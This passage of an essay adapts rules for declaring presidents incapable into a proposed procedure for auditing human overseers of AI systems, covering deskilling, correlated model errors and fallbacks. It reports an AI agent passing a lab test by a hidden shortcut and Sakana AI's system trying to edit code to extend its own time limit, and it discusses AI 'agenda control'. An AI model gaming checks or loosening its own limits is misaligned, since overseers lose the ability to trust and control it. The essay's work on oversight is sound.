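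On February 9, after 78 days, both houses of the National Assembly made Jonathan acting president anyway. Yar'Adua had told the BBC by telephone in January that he would return to work when his doctors allowed it. The Senate's president, David Mark, said the interview was "as good as the letter envisaged by the constitution", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Nigeria vice president now acting president*. Some lawyers doubted that the Assembly had the power to do this. Its decision was sensible but had a weak legal basis, and a less scrupulous parliament could use the same reasoning to treat any remark by a president as a resignation.

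The Senate had also resolved that Jonathan would step down once Yar'Adua wrote that he was back. Two weeks later, Yar'Adua's circle flew him home at night. *Has Nigeria's First Lady seized control of the nation?* (Howden, 2010) reported that Yar'Adua's wife, Turai, let almost nobody see him and that Jonathan had tried three times to see him and failed. An analyst told The Independent that those close to Yar'Adua knew "that if he's gone they're gone". According to a secret memo quoted in The Hindu, Jonathan admitted to American diplomats that "everyone's confused" about who was in charge. A signed letter from the sickroom would have met the Senate's condition, even if nobody outside could tell whether Yar'Adua understood it. Jonathan remained acting president until Yar'Adua died in May.

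The National Assembly of Nigeria then amended the constitution through the *Constitution of the Federal Republic of Nigeria (First Alteration) Act, 2010*. If a president is away or unable to work and sends no letter within 21 days, a simple majority of each house must now make the vice president acting president. The ministers no longer have a say. If this rule had applied in 2009, the Assembly could have acted in mid-December, eight weeks earlier than it did.

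A missing letter is a good trigger because anyone can check for it without seeing medical records. The rule works less well for a president who stays in his palace, since the Assembly would first have to establish that he was unable to work. The provision for returning power to him is weaker still, because he needs only to write that he is available. The people around a captive president could therefore end the transfer by getting his signature.

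### A prime minister who acted alone

On November 7, 1987, Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, removed President Habib Bourguiba, who was 84 and had led the country since independence. Bourguiba had appointed him five weeks earlier. In his declaration, *Tunisia* (Ben Ali, 1987), he cited a medical report, pronounced the president "totally incapable", and took over the presidency and command of the armed forces under Article 57 of the constitution.

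The same man raised the question, relied on the doctors' report, announced the result and received the power. No court or parliament had to agree first. Six doctors, some of them Bourguiba's own, had given their opinion that day, according to the CIA memorandum *Tunisia* (1987). In other accounts there were seven.

Bourguiba really was failing. The CIA described him as increasingly feeble and erratic, and believed most Tunisians were relieved. It linked the timing of his removal to his demand for new trials and death sentences for Islamist leaders, a step it expected to cause violence. Observers quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Relief greets unexpectedly smooth changing of the guard in Tunisia* suspected a more personal motive, because Ben Ali apparently feared that Bourguiba was about to replace him.

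A correct diagnosis can therefore be used to carry out a coup. The doctors' finding may well have been right, so better doctors would not have prevented this one. A rule could have limited what Ben Ali gained by giving the interim presidency to someone else, or by barring him from the next election, as Algeria's rule later barred its interim head of state. Ben Ali promised democracy and an end to presidencies for life. Ten years later, MERIP's *Authoritarianism and Civil Society in Tunisia* (1997) described a widespread rumour that his government might strip opponents of their citizenship. He stayed in power until an uprising drove him out in January 2011.

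Making it harder to declare an office-holder incapable would have helped in Tunisia, where Ben Ali had strong reasons to seek a declaration, but would have made things worse in Nigeria, where ministers had strong reasons to avoid one. A better rule would not depend on people who benefit from the present arrangement to start an inquiry, and would give no extra power to whoever starts it.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

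Most of these rules treat a leader as either fit or unfit for the whole job. Senator Birch Bayh, who led the work on the Twenty-fifth Amendment, explained "inability" as being unable to make or communicate decisions about one's own competence, a test Wilson could probably have passed at times.

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, which also applies in Wales, asks a narrower question. It deals with private matters such as medical treatment and money, and it asks whether a person can make a particular decision at a particular time. She must be able to do four things:

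- understand the relevant information
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate the decision

If she cannot do one of them because of an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, she lacks capacity for that decision. The Act presumes that people have capacity, requires others to help them decide where practicable, and does not treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity.

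Under this approach, a person might be able to choose a carer but not judge a merger. The court left open whether this was true of Sumner Redstone. The approach also allows a smaller remedy, because someone else takes over only the decisions the person can't make. Similarly, the Regency Act lets "Counsellors of State" carry out selected duties when a monarch has a minor illness.

Under the Act, an official who approves AI recommendations unread has capacity, because she has no impairment. But she cannot weigh a long file in the 29 seconds she has for each one, and she cannot understand a document that the AI system leaves out. A rule for overseers could drop the impairment requirement and test the Act's four abilities under her normal working conditions. It would also have to test whether she can check the facts without the system and whether her refusals take effect, which the Act does not.

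### A proposed rule for overseers of AI

The following rule is a proposal that combines parts of the older rules. Its numbers are starting points that an institution would have to test.

| Part | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A failed audit, a refused audit, a refusal that staff or software bypassed, a workload above a published limit, 21 days without independent contact with the overseer, or her own request |
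| Evidence | The four abilities, independence and effective refusal, tested on real kinds of decision under normal conditions |
| Who decides | Any three of five outsiders, whom a court or national audit office appointed beforehand |
| Interim state | The AI system loses its power to carry out serious or irreversible decisions, and a stand-in takes over any the overseer cannot make |
| Return | A new test and a new decision by the same panel, after which the system's powers come back in stages |

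These rules fix the triggers in advance because colleagues tend to put off deciding whether an office-holder is incapable. Chief Executive's *A Healthy Approach to CEO Illness* describes a CEO with cancer whose managers covered for him while the board accepted his assurance that he could do the job. Revenues were falling and the company had a succession plan, but he would not step down even temporarily, and the board waited for him to recover.

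A trigger should open an inquiry without deciding its outcome, because good overseers sometimes fail by bad luck. Suppose auditors plant 30 errors each quarter and an overseer must catch at least 20 to pass. An overseer who catches half of such errors on average would fail about 95% of the time. One who catches 80% would fail in only 2.6% of quarters, but would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a year.

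The panel must exclude the system's supplier, the overseer's superiors and anyone who might take her place, but it should hear from all of them because they know things an outsider does not. Panel members could still come to depend on an AI system to summarise the evidence, so they need staff who can read the original files.

As soon as a trigger occurs, the AI system may still sort files and write drafts, but it may not make large payments, cancel anyone's benefits or change its own permissions and logs. Nobody may install a new model or edit the system's instructions without the panel's consent, much as a regent may not alter the succession. The overseer keeps her post while the panel investigates. The restrictions stay if the panel has not ruled within 14 days, so an institution that wants the system's full powers restored has a reason to cooperate.

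The main difference from the rules for leaders is that Section 4 and Article 57 transfer power from one person to another, whereas here most of the power goes to nobody for a while. A false alarm wastes time and money but does not install a rival, so a sensitive trigger is safer here than it would be for an elected president, whose removal also overrides the voters' choice.

Someone could still abuse this procedure. An operator who dislikes a strict overseer might double her caseload so that she fails an audit, then propose a more compliant replacement. The panel should examine her working conditions before her performance, and choose the stand-in from a list that the institution does not control. The stand-in should face the same audits and should not be able to get the permanent job through that inquiry. These precautions would not stop someone who only wants to slow the institution down,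 such as a company hoping to delay a regulator, so the panel also needs the power to lift the restrictions within a day or two if a trigger turns out to be false.

Before full powers are restored, the overseer or her successor should have to pass a fresh test in ordinary conditions, and the panel should have to certify the result by the same majority. A letter from the overseer, which would be enough in Nigeria, should not be enough here, and neither should an assurance from the supplier. Decisions made in the interim should stand unless someone properly reverses them. Britain's Regency Bill of 1811, in the text that Hansard preserves, similarly kept a regent's acts in force after the king's return until the king countermanded them. Decisions from before the declaration are harder to deal with, because the overseer may have signed thousands without making them. Outside reviewers could re-examine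 a random sample, and anyone she refused could ask for a new decision.

### A healthy overseer with too many cases

The head of the hypothetical flood-repair agency missed every planted error in her normal work but caught most of them after a warning. She is plainly capable under the Mental Capacity Act, but her failed audit starts an inquiry under the proposed rule. The panel would probably find that she could not weigh 31 applications a day, though she could weigh fewer.

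An overseer who needs 30 minutes for each check can do 16 in an eight-hour day. If her agency assigns her more than that, it needs a second reviewer, and replacing her with someone equally good would not help. The finding should therefore describe her decisions and the conditions she worked under, and avoid the word "incapable", because an overseer who expects that label will not report that she is overwhelmed.

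The interim state could hurt the people the agency serves. Until a second reviewer arrives, about 15 applications a day would go unread, or 300 after four working weeks, and some of those families have no roof. The panel might let the AI system pay each applicant a small, fixed advance if the agency tells them that no person reviewed the payment. The automation would then be open, the small amount would limit the damage from mistakes, and a person would still decide the full grant.

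If she still misses most planted errors with more time, at 16 cases a day, she may trust the system too much to check its output. The panel could then ask for a different reviewer. If several careful people fail in the same post, the agency should stop claiming that a person makes these decisions, and the law would have to treat the decisions as automated.

### An institution that cannot safely stop

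Suppose an AI system adjusts the power stations on an electricity grid every few seconds. A shift manager approves its plan for the next day, including which districts would lose power first in a shortage. An audit shows that she approves any plan she is given. Nobody could make the adjustments by hand, so switching the system off might black out a region.

The rule can still work if engineers have divided the system's powers beforehand. The AI would keep making fast adjustments within limits the engineers had already set. It would lose the power to change those limits, choose which districts to cut off or sign contracts with generators. A stand-in team would make those slower choices using a simpler plan, with more spare generating capacity running than usual. The extra capacity would cost more, but it would give people enough room for error to do the work.

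Such an arrangement needs regular drills. The supplier benefits from claiming that its system can't safely do less, and only a drill under outside engineers would show whether that is true. If the drill fails, the panel can declare that the shift manager no longer decides, but it has nobody to put in her place, and no incapacity rule can solve that problem. It could order the grid company to build a fallback by a fixed date and to tell the public that the AI system will remain in control until then.

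A storm could also strike while the restrictions are in force. The stand-in and one on-call panel member might then jointly restore a particular power for 24 hours, with a public record and automatic expiry. The full panel should review each use, since anyone who wanted the system's full powers back could otherwise keep declaring emergencies.

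## Ways to keep human authority real, and what they cost

An incapacity rule takes effect only after an office-holder has stopped deciding. By then, the people who could replace her may have lost the same skills, or may rely on the same AI system. An institution can try to prevent this by protecting the office-holder's information, understanding, independence and power to refuse. Maintaining that protection is a daily burden, even on days when the AI makes no serious mistake.

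### A second route to the facts

A correct result can hide a bad method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on its own routine tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they traced how the agent had reached its answer.

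An office-holder needs to be able to open the original records without asking the system that summarised them. She also needs some information that never passes through that system, such as letters from applicants or calls from field staff. Otherwise she may never learn what the system left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls this danger "agenda control", in which an AI shapes the options people see without casting a vote.

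Even a simple task can leave a long record. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, classifying a fly's leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in opposite phase, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. An agency could similarly compare the grants it has approved with the money that left its bank account. Such checks take seconds, but they catch only faults that somebody anticipated. In the fly task, an agent could shift every label by one video frame, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one, and the graph would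 still look plausible. The office-holder therefore still has to read some complete files, and reading two a day would take about an hour.

Suppliers may resist giving customers this access. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations adopt an agent only if the supplier grants access to logs and the right to an independent assessment, because a customer who waits until something goes wrong depends on the supplier's goodwill.

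### Regular work without the AI

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending to AI agents Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they stop practising. It adds that an overseer's approvals may also change the agent. If a developer treats approval as a sign of success and trains on it, and a tired overseer approves plans that are confident and easy to skim, the next version will learn to write more plans like that. This is a position paper with no new experiment, and the effect on training is a hypothesis.

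The evidence on lost skill is mixed. The best-known study comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. But Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that some other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

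A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it. Their odds of finding one could plausibly have fallen by as much as 24%, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, but the Polish study estimated a larger fall of 31%. In both studies the doctors still carried out every examination themselves, which gave them much more practice than an official gets from only approving finished drafts.

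Airline pilots are a closer comparison because automation does most of their routine work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what came next and recognising failed instruments. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 pilots, concluded that automation erodes fine hand control as well. For officials, the equivalent of the pilots' weakest skills would be identifying the deciding issue in a case and noticing that a document is wrong, so officials should practise these without AI help.

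Newcomers may be at greater risk than experts, because they may never acquire the skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which access to AI reduced programmers' mastery of an unfamiliar software library. In another trial it describes, unrestricted AI harmed students' mathematics, but a tutoring system designed to guide them largely avoided that harm. An institution that needs competent overseers in ten years should protect its trainees' practice first.

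Suppose the head of the flood-repair agency normally checks 16 applications a day, and deciding one from scratch takes her two hours. If she works without AI one day in ten, she gets through 148 applications every ten days instead of 160, a loss of 7.5%. In return, the agency keeps someone who can do the job without AI, and it gets a few decisions that the AI did not influence, which it can compare with the AI's.

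### Rival advisers

A second AI adviser is cheap, and it seems to offer what a ruler gained from competing ministers. Its value depends on whether the two advisers make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to choose the better of two answers and compared their errors with trusted labels. They estimated how many independent judges a group of n models is worth with this formula:

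n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, ρ was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)).

| Group of models | Models | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote correct |
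|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Leading models from three companies | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The most independent group was not the most accurate, since the small models brought different errors but also more of them.

Suppose two advisers are each wrong in 8% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.56. In 1,000 cases, the first makes 80 errors. The second repeats about 48 of them and disagrees with the first on the other 32. If their errors were independent, it would repeat only about 6. An official who investigated every disagreement would look at about 64 cases and find about 32 of the first adviser's errors, which is a good use of her time. But she should not treat the advisers' agreement as proof that they are right.

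Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing different model families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but left a shared blind spot. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no reliable difference between same-family and different-family pairs.

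Advisers also lose independence by reading each other's work. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), groups of agents that exchanged views ended up more extreme than the same agents working alone, and in 53 runs every agent that held a view finished on the same side. The official should therefore collect each adviser's answer before either sees the other's. She should also write down beforehand what a good decision must achieve. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains that an AI reviewer without an outside standard can only check the work against itself.

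A second supplier gives better protection against a dishonest operator, who would have to control both systems to make them recommend the same contractor. That protection fails if both suppliers build on the same model and someone trained a preference for that contractor into it. Customers can check for a shared model without relying on what the suppliers tell them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a method that identified a model's family with 94% accuracy without access to its training data.

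None of these studies tested whether a rival adviser would have helped the analysts in Anthropic's experiment, who were choosing between sound options. A rival told to argue for the other option might have made them think longer, or they might just have followed whichever system argued better.

### A refusal the institution can survive

Officials will rarely say no if the only way to do so is to stop every payment. A fallback makes it easier to refuse. For example, a benefits agency that suspends its AI system could pay everyone last month's amount for four weeks while staff decide urgent new claims by hand. Some people would get too much or too little, but an official's refusal to sign would not leave anyone without money.

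The agency has to keep staff who can do this, records they can read without the AI, and a list of which claims come first. It also has to practise running on the fallback, and doing so for one working day each quarter would take less than 2% of the year. Passi and Singh add that an organisation should specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access to other systems or demand that it redo the work. They also warn that a pause button is useless if the person responsible for it can't tell when to press it.

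The argument for fallbacks is based more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments. It is strongest early on, because RAND expects dependence on AI to become hard to reverse once people have lost the necessary expertise and AI is part of many connected decisions. An agency that waits until ten years after its examiners retired to build a fallback may find nobody qualified to staff it.

### Fewer and larger decisions

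The arrangements described so far all take the office-holder's time, and approving every step uses it up. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every mark but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the kinds of answer the AI was likely to mark wrongly.

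An institution can instead ask people to make fewer but more important decisions. The head of the flood agency could decide which homes have priority, approve a plan for the quarter, and cap what the AI may pay without her approval. She would personally make any irreversible decision, such as ordering a house demolished. If that left three cases a day, she could spend half an hour on each and still have most of the day to read files and work unaided. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which software limits what an agent may do alone and the agent groups related actions for review. Users of Claude Code reject its plans far more often than its single commands, which suggests that they have more to contribute when reviewing plans.

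A plan can still mislead the person who approves it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. It is also hard to decide how much to specify, and the scientists in the biology laboratory argued about this at length. The agent had to invent much of the method when its instructions were brief, but writing detailed instructions meant the scientists did much of the thinking themselves.

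Limits work only if the agent cannot change them. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Limits should also cover the total volume of decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

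People do not automatically judge more independently when a decision is larger. Anthropic's agent settled large choices for the analysts, such as how to define productivity. An official who approves one AI-written plan a quarter could lose more authority by signing it than by signing a thousand routine approvals, so she most needs a competing draft, and time to compare the two, for that plan.

### If the AI decides better

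The strongest objection to these measures is that human review can make decisions worse. Suppose reviewers are as accurate as the *EduPanel* experts, catching 44% of errors but also objecting to 10% of correct decisions, and they reverse every decision they object to. If the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000, they would correct about 4 errors and introduce 99. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

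Real reviewers can take a second look before they reverse a decision, but this makes a family without a roof wait longer. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two would alone, although most of the experiments used older and simpler systems. Keeping reviewers alert also becomes more expensive as the AI improves, according to an analysis that *Flow-by-Flow* cites. One could argue that an honest institution would therefore stop the reviews, tell applicants that software decides, and spend the money on something useful. Clerks would also no longer be blamed for decisions they could not have checked.

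For routine, reversible decisions this objection is largely right. Three considerations limit how far it goes.

People may accept a decision only if someone answerable to them is responsible for it. Legitimacy in this sense doesn't usually require a human to approve each case. For example, computers work out tax bills, but parliaments set the rates and voters can remove the government. For some decisions, such as a prison sentence or the use of lethal force, many people believe the person affected is owed someone's judgement. Legitimacy then supports having a human decide each case after reading the file, rather than just signing it.

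The claim that AI decides better also depends on who chose the measure. The agent that used a single fly scored well on the laboratory's test but failed by the standards of the science. Aims also change, and a system may keep accurately pursuing last year's priorities. Somebody therefore needs the power to change the system's objective, and enough sampled cases to know when to use it. For this purpose, people need to approve in advance only those acts that nobody could put right afterwards.

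The third consideration is capture, meaning that an operator or a small group takes control of the system for its own ends. A reviewer who signs everything does nothing to prevent this. Separate control over the system's instructions, a second supplier and the power to dismiss the first supplier would protect against it better. Human approval of individual acts does help where the institution uses force, as in arrests and attacks, because soldiers and police officers may still refuse an order. This reason hardly applies to decisions such as housing grants.

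Even if an institution keeps only the power to redirect or dismiss its AI system, using that power requires people who understand the work, information from outside the system and a working fallback. If the institution ends routine review, its staff lose the practice that review gave them, so it becomes more important that they regularly do the work without AI.

### The price of acting alone

Suppose an insurer earns $15 on each claim it handles, and a half-hour check by a person costs $20. An insurer that checks every claim loses $5 on each one, while a competitor that charges the same prices and skips the check makes a profit. Checking one claim in 20 would cost an average of $1 per claim. Fewer, larger human decisions are therefore easier to sustain in a competitive market than human approval of every case, whether or not they work better.

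Some protections benefit the institution that pays for them. A fallback keeps an insurer running when its supplier has an outage, and a second supplier gives it a better bargaining position. Companies may buy these even if no law requires them to. Other protections mainly benefit outsiders, such as a proper hearing for an applicant or safeguards against a dishonest owner, so companies under competition tend to drop them. AI sellers have similar incentives, since Passi and Singh find that the market often rewards agents that finish work smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect.

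A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of acting first, provided a regulator can check compliance. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, proposes requiring a "demonstrated ability to override the system" rather than just the presence of a reviewer. A regulator could test every firm in the industry for that ability by watching a fallback drill or planting errors for reviewers to catch.

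No regulator has authority over rival governments in the same way. A ministry may fear that a foreign rival's AI will act in seconds while its own officials are still reading. It could still set goals and limits in advance and practise stopping its own AI, which would slow it little in a crisis. Requiring human approval of each military strike would slow it more, and a government is unlikely to keep that requirement for long if it believes its enemy has dropped it.
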